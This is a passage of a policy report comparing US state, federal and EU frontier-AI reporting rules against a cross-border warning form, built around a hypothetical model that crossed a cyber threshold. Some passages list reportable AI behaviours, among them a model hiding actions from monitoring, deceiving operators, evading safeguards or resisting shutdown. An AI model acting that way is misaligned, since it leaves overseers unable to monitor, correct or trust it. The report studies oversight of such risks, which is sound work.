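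In the March example, nobody has died, nobody has stolen the weights, and the model deceived no one, because it did what the testers asked. The company therefore has no incident to report on the day of the finding (12 March) or 15 days later.

The company still has to publish a transparency report if it releases the model. The report would summarize the results of its assessments, so if the release happens on 10 May as planned, California and everyone else will know by then, 59 days after the finding. For a model that a company sells soon after testing, this duty may close most of the gap, but it doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and giving it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. If the company gave the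 March model only to a few outside testers and used it for its own research for a year, it would not have to publish a transparency report in that time.

The summaries of internal use are meant for this situation, and they are the best answer to the objection that California can't learn of a crossing before release. How well they work depends first on when the next one is due. If it is due on 31 March, the Office could have the finding after 19 days. If the company submitted its last summary at the end of February, the next is due on 31 May, 80 days after the finding and three weeks after the planned release. The developer may also propose a slower, reasonable schedule.

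The statute refers to "written updates, as appropriate" in the same sentence. On a generous reading, this requires a company that finds something serious between two summaries to send an update. But the phrase could equally refer to updates of the schedule, and either way the company makes the first judgement about what is appropriate. It would therefore be hard to fine a developer for waiting until the next quarter.

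The subject of the summary is a bigger problem than its timing. The summary covers catastrophic risk from internal use of the model, rather than the model's capabilities. The 140 employees with access to the March model may use it under close supervision, and the company may reasonably conclude that this use is safe. It could then report that conclusion without mentioning the break-in, because the danger would come from outsiders after release or from a thief. A careful company would probably include the test result to explain its reasoning, but the California Legislature did not specify what the summary must contain.

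A developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. So it risks breaking the law if it announces that none of its models has reached a threshold when one has, but it may stay silent.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A tester who thought that managers were withholding the March finding could do this. But it depends on one person being willing to report and believing that the company's activities are dangerous, and a crossing with good safeguards may not be dangerous.

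### Who may see the reports

Under SB 53, the Attorney General or the Office may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't list foreign governments as recipients, so a Californian report could reach the Chinese government only if state officials chose to send it to the federal government and federal officials chose to send it on.

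The list of documents the Office may forward leaves out the summaries of internal use, and a separate clause requires the Office to restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The statute doesn't expressly forbid the Office to show a summary to a federal agency, and officials might find authority to do so elsewhere in state law. But California hasn't explicitly permitted the Office to forward these summaries, which are the only confidential documents that could contain the March finding before release.

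The Office will also publish a yearly report on incidents, starting on 1 January 2027. The report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so a foreign official couldn't tell from it which model was involved in which incident.

Anyone in Beijing can read an American company's framework and transparency report, without permission, on the day the company posts them. A foreign government may therefore learn about a released model sooner from the documents SB 53 requires than from the official channel, except for the redacted parts. The official channel would add the most information about unreleased models, since the law collects the least information about them.

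California could eventually stop receiving some incident reports. The Office may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, and that rule doesn't have to require developers to send California a copy. A developer that chose this option would report directly to the federal government, which would remove one discretionary step from the process leading to a warning.

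### What New York changes

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 does and lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident, so a crossing without harm is no more reportable in New York than in California.

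The main difference is that New York requires developers to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Governor Hochul's proposal had kept California's 15 days and covered only definite incidents. Legislators negotiated the stricter version.

When the reporting deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. Suppose engineers find logs that strongly suggest a model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring, and they need three weeks to confirm it. In New York, the report would be due three days after they found the logs. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, and report up to 36 days after finding the logs. The New York rule is closer to how the health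 regulations treat suspected cases.

New York also has looser rules on sharing documents. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and may, at its discretion, send incident reports and summaries of internal use to "other governmental entities". In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the bill's sponsor claims wider access to incident reports as one of the bill's improvements on California's law.

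The act doesn't define "governmental entity", so read literally the phrase could include a foreign ministry. The drafters probably didn't mean that, because the factors the office should weigh include coordination with other agencies, and the only recipient it must consider is the state's own Attorney General. The practical gain is that the office can send the federal government the summaries, which California's list omits.

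Some smaller changes would also help someone who had to write a warning:

- If a developer wants to send its summaries of internal use less often than every three months, the office has to agree.
- Large developers must name three contact people who can answer questions from the office or other governmental entities. A foreign government's follow-up questions would need somebody like this at the end of the line.
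- The act applies to frontier models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York. On its face this includes a Chinese company's model that New Yorkers use, if the company meets the tests for computing power and revenue.

The New York State Assembly's *A. 9449*, the companion bill, ends with a clause on rules, under which the office may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The examples include information after an incident and the filing of frameworks, but not a duty to report crossings. Because the list is open-ended, New York may be able to add that duty without going back to the legislature, although a company could dispute whether permission to "consider" a requirement is permission to impose it.

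### What Illinois changes

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties delayed for a year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the four-part definition and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred. Developers report to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Both may share these reports with the same kinds of recipient as in California, and the list of what they may share again leaves out the summaries of internal use.

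From 1 January 2028, Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must employ or contract people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published.

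The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries. It reports on any material deviations and on the company's internal controls. It doesn't have to run the model or repeat a capability test. If the company's framework calls for a cyber test before extensive internal use, the auditor would check whether the company ran the test and acted on the result, but wouldn't have to assess whether the test was hard enough to find the capability.

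An audit might still reveal a concealed threshold crossing, since the auditor can compare the company's internal results with what it published, but it would probably do so late. If a model crossed a threshold in March 2028 and the auditor delivered its report in December, the company would have another 30 days to publish a summary and send the state a redacted copy. No foreign government could use that as a warning. The audits may do more good indirectly, because a company that expects an outsider to read its files has a reason to write honest summaries.

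Illinois also requires the risk summaries in companies' transparency reports to be machine-readable, so that others can verify claims about a model more easily. This could help governments compare companies if the companies describe their results in similar terms, which the act doesn't require.

### The warning form, item by item

The table applies to large developers in all three states. Smaller frontier developers owe none of the risk information in it.

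| Core item | Required before release | Required at release | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability crossed | Only as part of a risk from internal use | Summary of assessment results | Partly covered, and late for a warning |
| Confidence | Nothing specific | Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Mostly missing |
| Affected domains | Nothing specific | Whatever the company's assessments covered | Partly covered |
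| Mitigation status | General plans in the framework | Steps taken under the framework, and restrictions on use | Partly covered |

An official filling in the form's entry for the capability crossed could combine the threshold in the company's framework with the result in its transparency report. This would work if the company had defined its threshold as a concrete task. If the company describes the threshold in general terms and then reports that the model has reached it, the official can only write the useless entry described in the previous section, and has no power under these provisions to ask for more detail about the task.

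The disclosure requirements are weakest on confidence, meaning how strongly the evidence supports a company's conclusion. A company must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, which is useful, but not whether they agreed with its conclusion. It doesn't have to report how many times the model attempted a task, how often it succeeded, how long it had or what tools it could use. It could summarise ten failed attempts as "the model did not succeed", although ten failures are only weak evidence that the model can't do the task. Some developers publish these figures in their system cards. SB 53 encourages, but doesn't require, disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practices.

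The definition of catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to test for the affected domains on the form: biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But a company doesn't have to state for each domain whether the model reached the threshold, stayed below it or wasn't tested. Cyberattacks directed by people may be missing altogether. No one has to identify the software, industries or countries at risk, which a receiving government would need most urgently.

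The three laws cover mitigation status better for released models, because the transparency report includes restrictions on use and the steps taken under the framework. But they don't require companies to report how the safeguards held up when testers attacked them. For an unreleased model, the state can read the company's general plans for protecting its weights, possibly with redactions. It has no right to be told how many people can use the model today, whether the weights are secure, or when the company will decide on release.

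## Federal reporting in the United States: the revoked order of 2023 and the bills of 2026

The federal government would be the one to warn China, yet none of the three state laws requires developers to send it their test findings. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to give the federal government the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, whether or not a model had harmed anyone. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Since June 2026, members of Congress have proposed two laws that would bring back some federal reporting, and Anthropic has drafted a third.

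### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of the order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts build weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Until Commerce wrote a fuller technical definition, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

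Companies had to report on:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which specialists try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The March finding would have fallen under software vulnerabilities.

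This came closer to the warning form than anything in the state laws. It covered capabilities, several affected domains, safeguards and the security of the weights, all for unreleased models. It was weaker on confidence, since a company could report a result without saying how many attempts it was based on. Until the guidance arrived, a developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no result to report.

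In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a rule to put the reports on a regular schedule. Each quarter, companies would have told the Bureau about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, including some about red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

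If the company in the March example had sent its notification in mid-April and received the questions the same day, its answers would have been due in mid-May, two months after the finding and a few days after the planned release. The Bureau might have learned of the finding sooner, because the company would have announced the training run months earlier and might already have been answering questions about the model. But the proposed rule did not require companies to report alarming test results promptly.

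The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct industry for national defence. Some Republicans and industry groups objected that a law about military supplies was a poor basis for supervising AI. The act also keeps information that officials collect under it confidential unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. A warning to another country that included a company's test results would probably have needed that determination.

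### What a compute figure tells another government

The order also made companies report the location and total power of large computing clusters. The threshold was a cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second at its theoretical maximum. In practice a training run might use about 40% of that, so the cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. The two thresholds therefore fit together: a cluster just large enough to report could train a model just large enough to report in a month.

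Compute has an advantage over a company's own capability levels because an operation is the same in every country. A foreign government that heard of a planned run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would know who was building a very large model and roughly when to expect it, and could start preparing its own tests. The six months' notice in the proposed rule would have provided this kind of information before any test result.

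Training compute can't be used to rank models by danger. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. GPT-5 was nevertheless much better at mathematics and programming, so a government that had received only the two compute figures would have worried about the wrong model. Epoch explained that OpenAI had put more effort into the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, where extra compute produced larger gains, and had probably started from a smaller model. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again, so this may have been a temporary break in the trend.

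Training compute is also a weaker guide to a model's abilities because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model abilities one wouldn't expect from its own compute. A finished model can also do more when its developer gives it better software tools or more time per task, and neither changes the training figure. If the model in the March example had failed in February and succeeded in March because testers gave it better tools, its compute report would have been the same in both months.

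Governments may also be unwilling to share these figures. The location and size of a country's largest clusters would help a rival's intelligence services and military planners, but would not help that rival's hospitals decide which software to fix.

### From compulsory reports to voluntary access

Three days after revoking the order, Trump signed another that directed officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American AI leadership. The Commerce Department never finalised the quarterly reporting rule.

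The nearest thing to a replacement for the revoked 2023 order is an order from early June 2026, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It asks companies for early access to their models, FedScoop reported, but companies can decline, as the first section explained.

When a company agrees to give the government access to a model, that access can be better than a report. Government testers can count their own attempts, choose the tools and try again after a failure, so they can fill in the confidence entry without relying on the developer. But the order concerns access before release, and a company that keeps a model for its own use may never reach that stage. The tests the order describes are classified, so officials would have to clear the results for a foreign government before using them in a warning.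 The tests also cover cyber ability, so officials might learn nothing about biological risks.

### Three proposals side by side

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsors the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which is 16 pages long in its 23 June version. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the much longer *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The third text is Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act. Politico published it on 16 October while the company was circulating it in Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

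| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Dangerous capability or behaviour, theft of weights, near miss | Developer: critical safety incident. Evaluator: an earlier finding that safeguards were adequate no longer holds | Evaluator finds an "imminent enumerated risk". Developers also report major safety incidents |
| Harm needed? | No | For one of the four kinds of incident | Not for the evaluator's report, but the risk must be imminent |
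| Required content | Description, date of discovery, known causes, implications for US security or public safety | Developer: date, why it qualifies, link to internal use. Evaluator: evidence, whether catastrophe is imminent, corrective action | The evaluator's finding |
| Clock | 7 days, less if serious harm is imminent | Developer: 72 hours. Evaluator: 7 days, or 72 hours if catastrophe is imminent | 72 hours after the evaluator completes its assessment |
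| Recipient | Commerce, which informs congressional leaders | Commerce, and any state attorneys general who opt in | Commerce |
| Telling foreign governments | No provision | No provision | No provision reported |

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Only Moran's bill makes the discovery of a dangerous capability a reason to report in itself. A developer would have seven days from when it knows, or reasonably believes, that "reportable activity" has occurred. The term covers abilities as well as events:

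- capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure, on a scale that could seriously threaten national security or public safety;
- capabilities that could do the same for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, by helping people who couldn't otherwise make them;
- evidence that a model can, "when unprompted", greatly speed up AI research;
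- signs that a model is trying to deceive its operators, get round safeguards or resist shutdown;
- theft of the weights, or an attempt that had a credible chance of success;
- near misses in which luck, and not the developer's safeguards, prevented serious harm.

The company in the March example would have to report by 19 March, 52 days before the planned release. In California, it might not have to tell anyone until the release.

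The bill also deals sensibly with tests. California exempts deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Moran's exemption is narrower, because it doesn't cover behaviour that indicates what the model would do in real use, and it doesn't cover capabilities. Developers find most dangerous capabilities in tests, so exempting those would have left little to report.

The wording handles uncertainty less well. A company that can't rule out a capability could say that it doesn't "reasonably believe" its model has it. The company would be free to stay silent after ten failed attempts, although these are weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. The Secretary of Commerce could fix this, because the bill lets the Secretary add other capabilities or circumstances by regulation.

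Coverage would also depend on the Secretary, because the bill sets no compute or revenue figure. Commerce would have 180 days to write thresholds, based on capability or something else, and to designate the models and developers they cover. An unreleased model would not be covered if Commerce designated models by name, because Commerce wouldn't know it existed. If Commerce designated them by capability instead, a new model would presumably be covered as soon as it reached the threshold.

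The item on AI research is probably too narrow to matter. Researchers normally tell a model what to work on, so a developer could argue that a model that automated half of the laboratory's work at their request had done nothing unprompted. The cyber item may be too broad. "Materially enable or accelerate" is a low bar for recent models, and once most new models meet it, Commerce would receive similar reports on all of them. A report would then be useful only if it showed how the new model differed from the last one.

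The required contents are a good start compared with the warning form. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires a company to report, as far as it knows them, a description of the capability, the date of discovery, any safeguard failure and any other relevant cause. Later reports must add new information and the steps the company is taking to reduce the risk. The nuclear convention similarly provides for an early, partial message followed by updates. But the bill doesn't require the company to report how many attempts the testers made, which tools they used, or whether an outsider repeated the test. It covers implications for the United States, so a company would have no obvious reason to mention that hospitals in China use the vulnerable software.

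If a report shows an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving it. The limit for other reports is 30 days. A report on the March model would probably fall under the 30-day limit while only 140 employees could use the model, so Congress might hear on 18 April.

To address the worry that compulsory reports discourage candour, Moran would restrict how the government can use them. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate the company, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Agencies could still act on it to prevent harm. A company that fails to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. These terms would give developers a strong reason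 to report even embarrassing findings, but the restrictions would also make it harder for a regulator to respond to a report with new rules for that company.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June (Roll Call, 2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws. Trahan said she joined him because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. In July, the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

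The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident, even if it caused no harm. Read literally, that would have required a company to report each time a user got its chatbot to bypass a filter, which could mean thousands of reports a day. The July bill replaced this item with harm from a catastrophic risk, as in California, and added deception by the model. The change spares Commerce from handling all those reports, but it also removed the only item that would have required companies to tell officials when safeguards stopped working.

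The July definition still improves on the state laws in two ways. Theft of weights and loss of control are reportable even if nobody is killed or injured, so a developer would have to report a theft by a spy agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers help with a "cyber weapon", so it can include help to a criminal gang that directs the model closely, which California's definition probably doesn't.

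A crossing is still not an incident, so the March finding would fall outside the definition, as it does in the states. Large developers would again send a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless Commerce agreed to another schedule. Developers would publish a report when they released a model. Commerce would also get an unredacted copy of anything a developer published with redactions, which California doesn't require.

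The better chance of an early report comes from outside evaluators. The bill would license independent verification organisations to assess whether the largest developers manage catastrophic risk adequately. The assessments would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The evaluator would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to Commerce at least every six months. If new information or "emergent model capabilities" convinced it that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

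Whether the March finding would prompt a supplementary report depends on how the evaluator judges the safeguards. The evaluator might decide that a model in one data centre with 140 users was well contained, and wait for the next regular report. Or it might object that testers had got past the filter in 2 of 50 tries and that the company planned to release the model in May.

The evaluator's standard makes this harder to predict. The U.S. House of Representatives text treats risk reduction as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite considerable risk. That standard may be reasonable for Americans, who get many of the benefits, but a foreign government whose hospitals are exposed to the risk might weigh the same facts differently. It would receive no warning if the evaluator found that the benefits outweighed the risk.

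Once a report arrived, Commerce would be well placed to write a usable warning. It could require a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a finding, so officials could answer if Beijing asked how sure they were. It could also add items to the incident form by regulation. None of this would happen quickly, because the largest developers would have until a year after Commerce licensed the first available evaluator to hire one. That deadline could fall in the second half of 2028 even if the bill passed at the end of 2026 and Commerce issued its licensing rules on time.

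The Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and would not have to be public. The Secretary would have to publish a final order, with redactions where needed, naming the model and the conduct that created the danger. A foreign government might first learn of the problem from that final order.

Obernolte said the bill would bring timely reports of serious incidents and give developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The most disputed part is preemption, which means federal law would override state law. The June draft would have blocked state rules on AI development for three years. The July bill's preemption has no end date, but it covers only risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting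 for frontier AI. Gizmodo reported that Public Citizen, a consumer group, had called the June draft a "disastrous proposal" because it took powers from states in exchange for federal oversight that didn't exist yet.

A single federal recipient would help with warnings between countries, since reports would no longer have to go from a state office in Sacramento or Albany to Washington. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. The penalties are also higher than under state law. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, contrasted the June draft's fines of up to $1 million per violation per day with the states' caps of $1 million to $3 million. The July bill keeps the daily fine, so a company could be fined $30 million for filing an incident report 30 days late.

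### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft also makes evaluators responsible for the most urgent report. They would register with Commerce and periodically assess a developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

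The starting point of that deadline affects how long an evaluator can wait to report. The FRONTIER Act gives an evaluator 72 hours from its determination. Under the wording CNA describes, an evaluator that noticed the danger in the first week of an eight-week assessment might wait seven weeks and still be on time.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's casualty and damage thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. If evaluators use the same test, the March finding would probably not qualify in March, because only employees could use the model and its release was two months away. It might qualify in early May, but a warning then would give another country days to prepare instead of the weeks it would have had in March.

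The draft would also require developers to test for serious risks, publish reports on new models and report major safety incidents to Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic based the text on a policy framework that it published in June. That framework would cover models above 10²⁵ operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so the framework would include the 9 × 10²⁵ model that California's law doesn't cover. Anthropic's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds regular public reports on a developer's overall risk, which California and New York don't require.

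Many safety advocates disliked the draft. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Stanciuc's readers that he expected evaluators to compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. This would make a warning's confidence entry less reliable, since "an outside evaluator agrees" means little if the developer could choose an evaluator likely to agree.

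Bullock judged the draft as a whole more favorably, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered. He also thought its provisions on evaluators' access to information were better than the FRONTIER Act's. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him at length but rejects his favorable verdict. Bullock found the draft weakest on emergency shutdowns and on rulemaking, which he described as almost nonexistent. The lack of rulemaking matters more for warnings, because Commerce would have little power to add test details or affected countries to the reports if Congress left them out.

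He also argued for limiting the shutdown power because a President who disliked a particular AI company could abuse it. Anthropic has some cause to worry, because in June the government used export controls to make it suspend access to its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. His argument supports limits on what the government may do with information, but it gives no reason for the government to receive less of it.

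Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the text put the June framework into legislative language at lawmakers' request and didn't include everything the company wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). By 20 October, the company had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the section on preemption, which it admitted was not precise enough.

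### Passing a report to another government

Moran's bill lets Commerce share reports with other federal agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement. The FRONTIER Act limits developers' confidential reports to staff who need to know. Neither bill mentions foreign governments. The June draft would have had CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models, share best practices and coordinate red-teaming with allies and international partners. This was technical cooperation with friendly countries, and the July bill left it out.

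Although Moran's bill doesn't mention warnings to other states, the State Department could receive a report under it and draft a warning, because the President conducts foreign relations. But an official would have to work out, probably within hours, whether sending the warning was lawful. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' confidential business information unless the law authorises it. A description of what a model can do might be safe to send. The mitigation entry also needs the number of employees with access, the location of the weights and the failure rate of a filter, but these are more likely to count as confidential, so a cautious lawyer would strike them out.

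### Where the three texts stand

None of them is law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after that. The bill has six sponsors from both parties. Moran's June text has blanks for the bill number and committee. Anthropic's draft had no sponsor when Politico published it, and on 5 November Baker Botts still described it as an early, private draft.

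The bills' prospects are uncertain. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported in June that many observers thought the Obernolte-Trahan draft was unlikely to get out of committee, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The summer's security incidents have since made Congress more interested. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz fears that supporters of preemption will use the weeks after the November elections to replace the state laws with weak federal ones. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

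## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act is already law, unlike the bills in Congress, and it binds any company that sells a frontier model in Europe, including American and Chinese companies. It requires developers to assess the dangers of their models and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds a detailed report on each model. This report covers more of the warning form than any American state requires, but a company has to provide it only when it puts the model on the European market.

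The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these models through its AI Office. The EU has no part in the channel between the US and China, but the Commission may learn things about an American model that the US government has no legal right to demand, and could warn other states itself.

### The duties in the order a developer meets them

The Act's strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society that comes from abilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations.

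A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Developers can give notice early because they plan their training runs and set aside the computing power in advance, according to *Recital 112*, part of the Act's preamble, as copied by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The model in the March example would pass 10²⁵ after about 8% of its training, so the Commission might hear of it months before 12 March.

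The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition. A compute figure is enough, although it is a poor guide to what the model can do. The company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may reject this.

The developer must also keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. It gives this to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An official therefore needs a reason to ask, and in the March example the Commission has heard only that somebody is training a large model.

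The developer must test the model for risks, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds and protect the weights from theft. *Article 55* extends this to risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the main training run, according to guidelines quoted by PPC Land, a trade news site. A developer that plans to sell the March model in Europe should therefore be assessing it in March. But the Act doesn't require the developer to send its results to Brussels unprompted.

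The developer does have to report serious incidents "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by the harm that an AI system's failure leads to, directly or indirectly:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

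One death is enough to meet this definition, a much lower threshold than the 50 casualties in the American definition of catastrophic risk. But harm to someone or something must already have occurred, so the March finding does not count as an incident in either the EU or California. Developers have had little official help in applying the definition. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act, but leaves out the duty on general-purpose models.

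### Risk tiers in the code of practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter, the part on systemic risk, sets out ten commitments, beginning with a safety framework. The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework within five business days. California, by contrast, has access only to what the company publishes.

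The framework divides each risk into tiers, the code's version of capability thresholds. Four risks always need tiers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The cyber risk includes help to human attackers, so it covers a criminal gang that closely directs a model, a case California's definition probably misses.

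Companies still define their own tiers, so one company's second tier may be another's third. The requirement that tiers be measurable should still help. "Takes control of a simulated company network in at least one attempt in ten" would qualify, and an official abroad could understand it. "Meaningful help to attackers" would be hard to defend as measurable.

When a company judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must also leave a safety margin to allow for weak testing. Samwald and colleagues don't specify how large it should be.

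In the framework, the company also has to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and has to explain its assumptions. No American state requires anything like this. A government that knew in January that a company expected its models to be able to break into networks unaided by summer could start checking its hospitals' networks before any model reached that tier. A company could give a range too wide to be useful, but it would have to justify doing so.

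### What the model report contains

A signatory must give the AI Office a model report by the time it places the model on the market. The report includes:

- what the model can do, how the company developed it and how people have used it, including to build or test other models;
- all test results relevant to systemic risk, with the tasks, the scoring and the methods that testers used to draw out the model's abilities;
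- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- available reports by outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
- the safeguards and their limitations, and how the company protects the weights;
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what could make that judgement wrong;
- how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

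The samples help officials interpret a company's test results. If a company writes that its model failed to break into a network, an official can read what the model tried. It may have been close to succeeding when the time ran out, or it may have misunderstood the task. The AI Office can ask for more samples if five aren't enough.

| Item on the warning form | What the model report supplies | What an official might still lack |
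|---|---|---|
| Capability crossed | Tasks and results, to compare with the tiers in the framework | The date of the finding |
| Confidence | Test methods, results, samples and outside reports | The number of attempts, if the company gives only a score |
| Affected domains | An assessment of each of the four risks | The software, industries and countries exposed |
| Mitigation status | Safeguards, their limitations, security of the weights and the versions on sale | How many people have access today, and the date of the next review |
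| Sender, time and update number | A version number and a list of changes with each update | An office that answers questions from abroad |

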